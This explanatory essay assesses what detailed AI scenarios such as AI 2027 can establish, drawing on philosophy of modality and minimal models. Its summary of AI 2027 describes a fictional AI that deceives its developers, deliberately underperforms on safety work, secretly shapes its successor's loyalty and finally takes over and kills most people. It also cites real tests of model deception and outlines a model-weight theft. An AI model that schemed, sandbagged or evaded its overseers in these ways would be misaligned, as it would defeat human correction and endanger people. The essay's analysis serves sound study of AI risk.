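# What detailed scenarios of transformative AI can establish, and how to grade them

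## What are detailed AI scenarios, and what do their authors claim for them?

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, with actors, causes and usually dates. Since 2021, researchers, campaigners and governments have published many scenarios about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Some are short stories, while others narrate the future month by month, with footnotes, charts and forecasting models. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. All of them raise the question of what a reader is entitled to believe after reading one.

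A scenario describes in detail one path through the possible outcomes, whereas a probability distribution covers them all. Scenarios are awkward to judge because they usually give no probability for the whole path. An ordinary forecast is a single claim with a date and a probability, such as a 70% chance that some AI system will pass a given test by next June, and anyone can score it in June.

A detailed scenario shows the reader how one event might cause another, but it hides the range of possible outcomes. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario of that name, gives an example. The scenario has a single date, March 2027, for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. That date rests on estimates of how long several obstacles will take to clear. Scenario co-author Eli Lifland's 80% interval ran from two weeks to 18 months for one obstacle, and from one month to four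 years for another, making the system cheap and fast enough.

Fiction also follows a single path, but Kokotajlo (2021) argued in *What 2026 looks like* that most stories are written backwards from an ending, while real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to entertain. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Inference Magazine's reviewer recommended reading *AI 2027* as both a forecast and speculative fiction, and suspected its authors of reasoning backwards from the conclusion they expected.

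### Four kinds of scenario

Authors also claim different things for their scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) offers a "best guess" and names predictive accuracy as its goal. The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030 describe several different futures, and their use lies in comparing them. A scenario's point can also lie in how it differs from an earlier one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, gives the leading company two rivals only one month behind it, whereas competitors in *AI 2027* were three to nine months behind.

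*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same nonprofit released in July 2026, is a recommendation. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on both documents, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it "isn't another prediction" and called it a wish list and a road map. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its authors as saying, "We recommend an international deal between all major world powers". Other scenarios illustrate a danger. *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an earlier story that the AI Futures Project considers a good rival to its own, claims in its title only that AI "might" take over.

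These differences determine what counts as a failure. If the United States and China never sign a treaty on AI, that counts against a scenario that predicts one as its best guess, but not against a scenario that only recommends one.

### Where AI 2027 came from

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He had written it for an event called the Vignettes Workshop. He began with a history of 2022, took that history as given when he wrote 2023, and repeated the step up to 2026. He meant to continue until the story reached some final outcome, but did not publish any later years.

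In *What 2026 looks like*, he claimed only that he knew of no other trajectory that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. He admitted to making things up to get the detail he wanted, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held the divergence against him should produce their own trajectory from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. His claim only compares his story with other detailed ones, and even the most plausible of these can be very unlikely to come true.

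Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, who handled computer chips and security; and Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They again worked forward in time, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group plays out the arrival of advanced AI, and on feedback from over 100 people.

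AI Futures Project also invited criticism. According to its *About Us* page, it offered $100 for each error found, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

### What happens in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and each system helps build the next. The authors measure this speedup with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, one week of research with AI help achieves as much as 1.5 weeks without it.

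| Date in the story | Leading system | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | AI coding help starts to pay off in research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top human research engineers; China steals it in February | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, in 200,000 parallel copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
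| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human at AI research | 50 |

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. *AI 2027* attributes this to OpenBrain's training process, which rewards success at hard tasks but, outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 therefore learns to look good, and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers grow suspicious when they find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, suggesting that it had been putting effort into doing them badly. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

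The story splits here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which reaches superintelligence (far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027 and makes itself indispensable to the government. The American and Chinese AIs push both countries into a robot-building arms race, then settle it in 2029 with a treaty that replaces both AIs with a joint successor. The humans believe the successor serves them, but in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

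In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down. It then builds a weaker system that must reason in English people can follow. The President has meanwhile merged the trailing American companies' computing power into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50% and lets it regain the lead. An aligned superintelligence arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with China's AI, which is still misaligned, and humanity survives under the power of the small group that controls the machines.

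The two endings differ in standing. The team wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control, so they fixed the outcome and looked for a route to it, much as Kokotajlo had said storytellers do. AI Futures Project noted that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation either. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland why the second ending existed. Lifland answered that the team wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic.

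### How much the authors claimed

The meaning of "best guess" is not entirely clear, because the authors described the scenario in several ways that do not quite agree. Lifland told Filan that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they tried to depict what they thought most likely. But he gave the specific goals they assigned to the AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, because any exact guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. Alexander, announcing the project in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that about four in five possible futures move more slowly.

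They also did not build the story by choosing the most likely event at every step, because, as Lifland explained, that would leave out shocks. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an uneventful month is always the most likely, so a writer who goes month by month will never include a shock. Yet over five years, the chance of at least one shock is about 84% if the months are independent. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thought in hindsight that they had probably included too few shocks.

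AI Futures Project was also less confident about the later parts of its story. It called the chapters up to the end of 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends. It thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. By October 2027 of the story, the writers were guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than any person, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Their tabletop exercises begin in April 2027 of the story, the last point that felt to them anything like a robust prediction, and both endings come after it.

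### Why the title says 2027

The date in the title has caused more confusion than anything else in the document. For the lead author 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. It was not the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The two come apart whenever a distribution has a long tail on one side, and forecasts of AGI do, since it could arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today. Some invented numbers for a forecaster in early 2025 show the effect:

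| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 20% | 32% |
| 2028 | 15% | 47% |
| 2029 | 12% | 59% |
| 2030 | 9% | 68% |
| Later or never | 32% | |

No year has a higher probability than 2027, so 2027 is the mode, while the median falls in 2029. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving odds of about two to one against its arriving by the end of that year.

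The real figures followed the same pattern. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI when AI 2027 was published as 2028, and Lifland's as 2031. The group wrote it because several newspapers had compared the old mode with newer medians, which made a real change of view look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than his earlier median and about three and a half years later than the year in the title. The group conceded that it had not reported the old medians very prominently. Alexander's announcement did give Kokotajlo's, and Alexander wrote there that one reason for leaving the story in 2027 was that it would have been annoying to change.

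### What a scenario could earn

Epistemic credit is the belief that a scenario justifies, and it comes in four sorts. The February 2027 theft can illustrate all four. A technical note to the story, which a user named Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Chinese spies might steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. They use an insider's credentials, split the file into 25 pieces on 25 servers, and copy it all out in under two hours.

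The note might earn credit for showing that such a theft is possible, or for showing how one would come about, which a security team could use even if nobody ever tried it. It might also earn credit for estimating how likely the theft is, and by when, or for showing whether a planned defence would hold up against this theft and others that go differently. A scenario can earn one sort of credit without the rest. For example, the account of the servers could be technically perfect without helping the reader judge whether China will attempt the theft.

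Readers also tend to confuse "possible", "plausible" and "probable". Something is possible if nothing rules it out. It is plausible if it also fits what we know about how the world works, so that no step needs a miracle or an unexplained change of character. It is probable, in everyday use, if it is more likely than not. For example, it is possible and plausible that a particular lottery ticket will win, since some ticket has to win and each has the same chance, but it is very improbable. Lifland says that his team aimed for as much plausibility as the detail allowed. This does not mean that the story is probable, and he was clear that many of its details are not.

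Two ideas from probability explain why. The conditional probability of an event is its probability assuming that something else has happened. Under the conjunction rule, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. Suppose a commuter makes the same journey 100 times. Her first train is late on 30 days, and she misses her connection on 15 of them. She also misses it on 7 of the 70 days when the train is on time. The conditional probability of a missed connection, given a late train, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The probability of both a late train and a missed connection is only 15%, which is lower than the probability of a late train (30%) or of a missed connection (22%).

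The 15% is the chance of the first event times the chance of the second given the first (0.3 × 0.5). The same rule applies to the story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, because each year in it assumed the years before. The probability of the whole story is that of the first year, times that of the second given the first, and so on through 2026.

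## Can a story about the future show that something is possible?

A very improbable story can still show a reader that something could happen. Many people who doubt that AI could take over have never estimated the odds, because they can't see how software on a company's servers would come to control anything. A month-by-month account is a sensible answer to that doubt. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could happen or could have happened without claiming that it does or did happen that way.

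The philosopher William Dray introduced the idea in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) with an example from baseball. A radio announcer describes a long fly ball that is going to hit high on the fence, then reports that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know the fence is 20 feet high are baffled, since nobody can jump that high. Then they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform and caught the ball there.

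In Dray's view, the ladder is a complete explanation because it removes the listeners' reason to think the catch could not happen. They hadn't asked why the catch had to happen, and the ladder doesn't explain that, since the fielder could have slipped, dropped the ball, or never thought of climbing. Whether a how-possibly explanation is good therefore depends on who is doubting. Someone who thinks AI can't take over because it has no body needs to hear about robot factories and people working on the AI's instructions, but that account won't help someone who thinks the company would notice and switch the AI off.

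Dray's listeners already knew that the catch was possible, because it had just happened, and only needed to learn how. Readers of a story about the future, such as *AI 2027*, have no such event to start from. These stories are usually written in the hope that explaining how something could happen will also prove that it can. This works only if the things the explanation relies on, like the ladder in Dray's example, exist.

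### What a how-possibly explanation is

Philosophers since Dray have disagreed about how these explanations relate to ordinary ones. In 1990, the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon treated them as unfinished how-actually explanations, which are accounts of how something did come about. A biologist guesses at the conditions that made a trait useful, then looks for evidence of those conditions. As the evidence comes in, the guess becomes an account of what happened.

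Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation by what they claim. A how-actually explanation establishes that one thing happened because of another, while a how-possibly explanation establishes only that it could have happened for that reason. On this view, models provide evidence for either claim but are not themselves the explanation. The same applies to scenarios, so a reader can accept that *AI 2027* describes a takeover in great detail and still ask how much evidence it contains that such a takeover is possible.

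Persson's *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) describes three kinds of how-possibly explanation and argues that each has a place in science. The catch can illustrate all three. The listeners may discover that nothing they believed ruled the catch out, or that one of their beliefs was wrong, such as that the fielder was standing on the ground. They may instead collect candidate accounts, such as a ladder or a teammate's shoulders, without yet asking which is true. Or they may learn part of the truth, for example that the fielder climbed something, and leave the details for later. A scenario can correct a mistaken belief about what is impossible, and it can add to the list of candidates. But a scenario written in 2025 cannot give a partial account of how a theft in 2027 came about, because the theft has not happened yet at the time of writing.

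Knowing that something is possible is also different from knowing how it is possible. Someone who has watched a conjuror's trick knows that it can be done but may have no idea how. *How to Explain How-Possibly* calls this "imaginative frustration". On that account, a how-possibly explanation has to be a potential explanation of the thing, and it also has to relieve the frustration by enabling the person to imagine how the thing could come about.

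Long scenarios are good at relieving this frustration, which is probably much of their appeal. But a good novelist can do the same for time travel. We can learn something about the reader's imagination from that relief, but we need other evidence to learn whether the scenario is possible.

### Two meanings of "possible"

The question is ambiguous because "possible" has two meanings. Something is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out, and objectively possible if the world allows it, regardless of what anyone knows. The philosophers Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff use this distinction to clarify what scientists claim when they explore possibilities with models.

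For someone who has never looked it up, the trillionth digit of pi could be a 3 or a 7. At most one of these is objectively possible, since the digits of pi could not have been different. An outcome can also be objectively possible but ruled out by what someone knows. A coin that landed heads yesterday could have landed tails, but anyone who saw it knows that it didn't.

Something is epistemically possible if what we know doesn't rule it out. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, points out the paradox that the less we know, the more is epistemically possible. If an explanation earned credit simply because we couldn't rule it out, then the less we knew, the more explanations would earn credit. A reader who knows nothing about computer security would find every theft in every scenario possible, and would learn nothing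 from any of them.

Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), illustrates the problem with the example of a six-year-old child. As far as the child can tell, a neighbour of the same age might have hacked an offline Minecraft world and played in it at night while the computer was switched off. The child can't rule this out, but only because the child knows so little about hacking. It could not really happen. Anyone who took all such possibilities seriously would also have far too many to think about.

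Katzav therefore proposes a stricter test. A prediction counts as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures the domain's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. Meeting this test requires showing that circumstances and mechanisms like the known ones could bring the event about. Katzav's example is the claim that carbon dioxide emissions are delaying the next ice age. Early, very simple models gave figures for the delay, but Katzav thinks we knew too little then to take any of those figures seriously. Scientists began to treat a delay as an established possibility when richer models, which represented the climate system's structure at least crudely, also produced one.

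Our knowledge of superhuman AI is arguably at the stage climate science had reached when those early climate models were built. Nobody has a well-tested theory of what such a system would want or how it would behave. The parts of *AI 2027* about data centres, export controls or office politics are better grounded, because people know a lot about those subjects.

A story that fits only some of the relevant knowledge doesn't pass either. In *Modality and How-Possibly Explanations in Economics*, a 2021 session of the International Network for Economic Method, Grüne-Yanoff compared two models by Paul Krugman. The 1979 model explained how countries could trade even if neither had a comparative advantage. It fitted the trade data better than earlier models, and nothing economists knew ruled out the causes it proposed, though they had little evidence that these were the real ones. The 1991 model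 explained how industry might gather in a core region. Critics cited extensive research on how companies choose their locations, a process they thought too complex for the model to capture. Grüne-Yanoff concluded that a how-possibly explanation of this sort must be consistent with all relevant knowledge, not just a selection of it.

The number of stories doesn't help much either. In possibility theory, a formal relative of probability theory that Katzav recommends for climate predictions, each hypothesis has a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The degree for "A or B" is simply the larger of the two degrees:

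Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

Possibilities don't add up the way the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes do. If one climate model establishes that an outcome is fully possible, nine more models that agree don't make it any more possible. Likewise, ten scenarios that end in an AI takeover don't make a takeover more possible than the best supported of them does. Having several may still be useful, because each can address a different skeptic's doubts.

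*Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (Dethier 2023) challenges Katzav and others who would replace probabilities with possibilities. As Katzav reports the objection, all models simplify, and simplification alone doesn't make a model unreliable. Katzav replies that climate scientists usually have no reliable way to work out what a model's past successes imply for its uncertain predictions. AI forecasters are worse off, because nobody has yet watched an AI take over AI research, so their models have no past successes at predicting it. They can still give probabilities, as *AI 2027* does, but these are opinions, and a claim about possibility can sometimes rest on something firmer than opinion.

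### Checking an account of something that does not exist

Showing that something is objectively possible takes evidence, which is hard to get for things that don't exist. An engineer who tests a small wing in a wind tunnel can later compare it with the full-sized wing in flight. Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, argues that we judge models in general by this kind of comparison, because a model's basic purpose is to stand in for its target. When the target is merely possible, nobody can compare the model with it and correct the model. Tan therefore raises the reliability problem, which is how a method that never receives such corrections could be a reliable guide to what is possible.

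Such models can describe systems that could not exist. Ecologists use a pair of equations, the Lotka-Volterra model, to show how the numbers of predators and prey could rise and fall together. The equations treat populations as continuous quantities, so, as Tan notes, an ecosystem that matched them literally would contain infinitesimal fractions of animals and could not exist. We may still learn something about foxes and rabbits from the model, but its output alone doesn't prove that the system it describes is possible.

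Scenarios have an advantage here because we can eventually compare their dated predictions with what happened. If China steals a leading American model in 2027, the theft was possible. But events can hardly ever show that something was impossible, because many things that could happen never do. Readers also usually want to know whether something is possible before the predicted date.

One way to get evidence sooner is to run a simulation. Tan accepts this where the rules of the simulation come from a well-supported theory. Where they come from the model itself, the simulation leaves open whether the model is right. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises have this weakness because the players start from a situation that the project wrote. If an AI takes over in most of the games, that may be evidence of what people would do in that situation, but it can't show that the situation could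 arise.

Well-supported theory can also directly justify a claim that something is possible, an approach Tan credits to the philosopher Bob Fischer. Engineers know how fast data moves between servers and what an administrator's credentials unlock, so they can work out whether a thief could copy a given file in two hours. There is no comparable theory of what goals a machine smarter than its makers would have.

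Some philosophers instead ask whether the imagined world is credible in the way a realistic novel is. Tan repeats Sjölin Wirling's 2021 counterexample, Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*. The story is perfectly coherent, but it depends on people who can see the future, which may well be impossible. Credibility also concerns only the story itself, whereas Tan wants to compare the story with the thing it describes.

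Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, suggests that some very simple models accurately represent real things, even though they offer only possible explanations of them. Tan considers it promising to read such models as being about actual targets. This reading also suits scenarios. A reader can take *AI 2027* as an account of today's companies, governments and AI systems, and of what they are disposed to do under pressure, and can check parts of that account now.

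The most practical reply is to argue from similar cases. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling (2022) illustrates this idea, which comes from the philosopher Sónia Roca-Royes, with an example about horses. Joey has never jumped a 1.3-metre fence, but Clover and Milton, who are the same breed and size as Joey, have. Whatever has happened is possible, so the jump is possible for Clover and Milton. Because Joey resembles them in the ways that matter for jumping, we may conclude that Joey could do it too.

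The method works only when the two things are alike in the ways that matter, and those ways change with the question. Clover is a mare and has had a foal, but this doesn't show that Joey, a stallion, could have one. If no similar horse has ever cleared 2.55 metres, the method doesn't show whether Joey could, and we should remain agnostic.

Sjölin Wirling proposes that scientists can often build a similar case when they can't find one. For example, instead of releasing a new virus into a city to see whether it spreads, they can simulate its release in a model of the city. If the model resembles the city in the relevant ways, what happens in the model is evidence of what could happen in the city.

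Any step in a scenario can have four kinds of support. The step may have happened already, which proves that it is possible. Something similar in the relevant ways may have happened, or a model may have produced the step. If none of these is true, the only support is the story itself.

### Shown, ruled out or merely stated

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer than AI forecasters have, and the philosopher Gregor Betz has developed a vocabulary for it. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued that scientists who can't give policymakers reliable probabilities should distinguish several types of possibility. His scheme reduces to three grades. Scientists have shown a development to be possible if they have demonstrated that it is consistent with current scientific understanding, and they have ruled it out if they have demonstrated that it isn't. A development is merely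 stated if someone has thought of it but scientists have demonstrated neither.

People often make the mistake of treating something as impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in 2001 based its range for future sea levels entirely on climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range excluded higher sea levels because the models couldn't produce them, even though nobody had shown that they were impossible. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover because there is no evidence for it makes the same mistake.

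Believers in a scenario are prone to the opposite error of inferring that something is possible because a model produced it. Betz notes that the result is only as well supported as the model's assumptions. If some of them are known to be false, as they are in most climate and energy models, the result may also be inconsistent with what we know. Katzav thinks Betz asks for too much, because nobody can check a prediction against everything we know, so Katzav's own test requires only approximate knowledge of the basic mechanisms. Both standards are much more demanding than "we can't rule it out".

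Ruling something out is hard too. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed it to make stable black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that the argument covered only theories that someone had thought of. Even without evidence, a scenario can help by stating a possibility that nobody had considered, which others can then investigate.

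Betz also warns against inferring "we can bring this about" from "this could happen". The number of sun-like stars in our galaxy could be even, but nobody can make it so. In 2011, the conservation group WWF published a scenario in which the world runs almost entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and called this a goal that "we can and must achieve". Betz objected that the scenario relied on many favourable circumstances that no government could guarantee. Readers could make the same mistake with the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which humans stay in control thanks to a close vote and a replacement system that turns out to be aligned. Even if that ending is possible, it doesn't follow that a government that copied the plan would get the same result.

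### Five steps of AI 2027

A step is essential if a scenario's main outcome would not follow without it. The race ending of *AI 2027* includes five important steps, although a takeover might still happen without the theft. The support for each step depends on how strongly it is worded, so the table gives both a modest version and the version the story uses.

| Step | Modest version | Version in *AI 2027* |
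|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | AI makes part of the work more efficient: **observed case** | AI multiplies algorithmic progress by 50: **model** |
| A rival steals a model | An insider takes AI secrets for a rival: **observed case** | China copies the weights of a leading model: **close analogue** |
| A model deceives its developers | A model hides something in a test: **observed case** | A model pursues a secret plan over months: **close analogue** |
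| Competition keeps it running | Companies loosen safety commitments because of rivals: **observed case** | Leaders keep using an AI that they suspect of plotting: **close analogue** |
| It takes control | Gaining power serves many different goals: **model** | An AI gains control of the world: **story alone** |

AI has already sped up AI research. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to improve algorithms. It found a faster way to do a calculation that Gemini depends on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has also estimated how much AI speeds up research. But a 1% saving is far smaller than Agent-4's multiplier of 50, and the case for such a number rests on the scenario's forecasting models. As with Joey's fence, knowing that many horses clear 1.3 metres isn't enough to know whether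 any could clear 2.55.

The theft is better supported by evidence. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A month later, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers.

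Neither case involved the file of weights that Chinese spies take in the story, but both are close analogues because they involve the same motive and the same kinds of target, and in Ding's case an insider with legitimate access. Known facts about computer networks can settle most of what remains uncertain about whether the theft is possible. The detail in *AI 2027* is most useful here, because a security engineer can check today whether someone could copy a file in 25 pieces from 25 servers without setting off an alarm. A company that thinks this would work on its own servers has learned something important, however likely an attempt is.

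In tests published in September 2025, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research also found that models from several companies sometimes deceived the people overseeing them by hiding things. This refutes the claim that a language model could never do so. Agent-4 does something harder, keeping one goal for months and coordinating many copies of itself. The tests are relevantly similar if long deceptions need only more of the abilities that short ones need, but less similar if a stable hidden goal is a different kind of thing from a bad habit that shows up in certain tests. Researchers disagree about this, and the story can't settle it because it assumes that Agent-4 has such a goal.

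The best evidence about competition comes from what companies say they will do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Older industries offer examples of what happens after a warning. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and airlines kept flying it after the first fatal crash until a second one more than four months later. The committee in *AI 2027* faces a stranger warning, a memo suggesting that the product is working against its makers. Still, the step requires only familiar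 human behaviour, and few readers will find it hard to believe.

The takeover itself has much weaker support. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to gain power, in the sense of keeping many options open. Real AI systems don't follow perfectly optimal strategies, and the proof doesn't show whether an attempt would succeed. People also sometimes argue from similar cases. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees largely because they are cleverer and cooperate better, and small groups of insiders have seized countries. But chimpanzees didn't build humans or have the chance to test them first, and the leaders of a coup need other people to obey them. It is hard to say whether these differences matter, and Sjölin Wirling would have us remain agnostic in such cases.

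On Betz's scale, the modest versions of the first four steps are shown to be possible, since they have happened. The story's versions of the theft and of the decision to carry on come close to that standard. Takeover is merely stated as a possibility, though nobody has ruled it out. A reader who was certain that takeover was impossible should be less certain after trying to name an event in the story that couldn't occur. The story justifies that change of mind, but many readers probably change their minds more than that.

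### Possible separately and possible together

Even if every step in a story is possible, the whole story might not be. Either of two candidates can win an election for a single seat, but they can't both win it. Similarly, suppose an AI company in a scenario has 100 units of computing power. It needs 70 to train its next model on schedule and 60 to run the 200,000 copies that do its research. The company can't do both at once, but a reader might not notice if the scenario describes one in its section on March and the other in its section on June.

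In possibility theory, the degree of possibility of "A and B" can never be higher than the lower of the two separate degrees, but it can be much lower. In the election, each candidate's victory has a degree of 1, but their joint victory has a degree of 0. So showing that each of five steps is possible sets only an upper limit on how possible the whole story is.

Unrelated steps are usually safe to combine. If one event happens in Texas and another in Shanghai, and neither affects anything the other depends on, it is hard to see how the first could prevent the second. The steps of *AI 2027* do affect each other, and some make others more likely. The theft of Agent-2 narrows the American lead, which makes OpenBrain's leaders more afraid to stop, and faster research leaves less time to examine each new system.

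Other steps make later ones less likely. The evidence that companies give in to competition comes from companies that had not caught their own AI plotting against them. A committee that had might behave differently, especially once the *New York Times* had obtained the memo. The models that deceived their testers in 2025 did so before anyone had much reason to look for months-long plots, whereas Agent-4 has to keep deceiving its developers after they have become suspicious. The theft should also make OpenBrain tighten its security, and some of the measures that stop spies from copying a model would make it harder for the model to act outside the company. The reader needs to know whether each step could happen after the earlier ones, but in all the observed cases the earlier ones had not happened.

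A full scenario is easier to check for contradictions than a list of dangers, because it puts all the steps on one timeline, with dates, budgets and named actors. The AI Futures Project's offer to pay for errors was a sensible way to look for contradictions. A scenario that survives a serious search deserves more credit than one nobody has examined. But critics can only compare the steps with what they know, and they know least about the last part of the story, so a contradiction there would be hardest to spot.

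## Does a simple model establish more than a detailed story?

Unlike scenario writers, economists and physicists often build minimal models, which leave out almost everything except the few factors they think produce the result. For example, a minimal model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, can consist of two short equations, with no companies, spies or committees. Models this simple can still teach us about the world, and one of the best-known in the social sciences needs only a sheet of paper and some coins.

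### Schelling's coins

The economist Thomas Schelling suspected that Black and white Americans could end up in separate neighbourhoods even if most residents had only a mild preference for living among their own group. A common view was that either governments had kept them apart or most residents had a strong preference. In the 1970s he published a model of how mild preferences could do this, which readers could try on a tabletop with pennies and dimes.

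Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes the procedure. The reader draws an eight-by-eight grid and scatters the coins over it, leaving some squares empty. Each coin stands for a person, whose neighbours are the coins on the surrounding squares. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type. The reader keeps moving discontented coins, each to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until every coin is content.

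Suppose a dime has eight neighbours, three dimes and five pennies. It stays put, because 38% of its neighbours are dimes. If one of those three dimes moves away, the first dime has two dimes among seven neighbours, or 29%, so it moves too. That leaves other dimes nearby with fewer dimes around them, and adds a dime to an area that probably has plenty. One move therefore sets off others, and the board tends to end up in blocks of pennies and blocks of dimes, even though every coin would have stayed where the other type outnumbered its own two to one.

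Sugden repeated the exercise with a computer program and got the same result. He reports that segregated areas eventually form whatever the limit on a coin's share of unlike neighbours, provided it is below 100%. With a limit of 100%, no coin ever moves and the board stays mixed.

Schelling's model is a counterexample to the claim that sharp segregation requires either a deliberate policy or a widespread wish to live apart, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what is necessary. Schelling wrote modestly that such an exercise might "disprove a few notions" and show that "certain mechanisms could work".

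Schelling's model showed that segregation alone is not enough to infer that a city's residents are hostile to each other, and that reducing racism would not necessarily end segregation. It did not show why Chicago or Detroit was segregated. American governments and lenders helped keep Black families out of white neighbourhoods, for instance by denying them mortgages, and the model can't show how much of the pattern this caused.

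### Why leave so much out?

Philosophers disagree about how a model this simple can teach us anything. Michael Weisberg argues in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) that a minimal model keeps only the factors that make a difference and is accurate about those. For example, explanations of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, often assume that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but a thin gas behaves as if they didn't, so a physicist can leave the collisions out.

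Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, think that we also need to know why everything else does not matter. Their main example is a crude simulation of a fluid, in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. No real fluid is built like that, but when physicists average over many particles, the simulation reproduces how a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

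Physicists can explain this success with a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces groups of neighbouring particles with their average. Details that disappear in the averaging can't affect the large-scale flow. After enough rounds, the grid and fluids with very different molecules all lead to the same result, so they belong to one universality class, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite their physical differences. The procedure also identifies what they have in common. For instance, particles affect only what is near them, and quantities such as momentum are conserved. According to Batterman and Rice, the explanation lies in showing why the other details disappear, not simply in identifying these common features.

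Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objected that this account would make explanation run in both directions. If the grid explains the water because they belong to the same class, the water should explain the grid just as well, but scientists don't explain a simple simulation by pointing to a river. Lange also argued that belonging to the class is itself a feature the grid and the water share, so the new account is not so different from the old one. And he saw no need to explain why the other details don't matter, since a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

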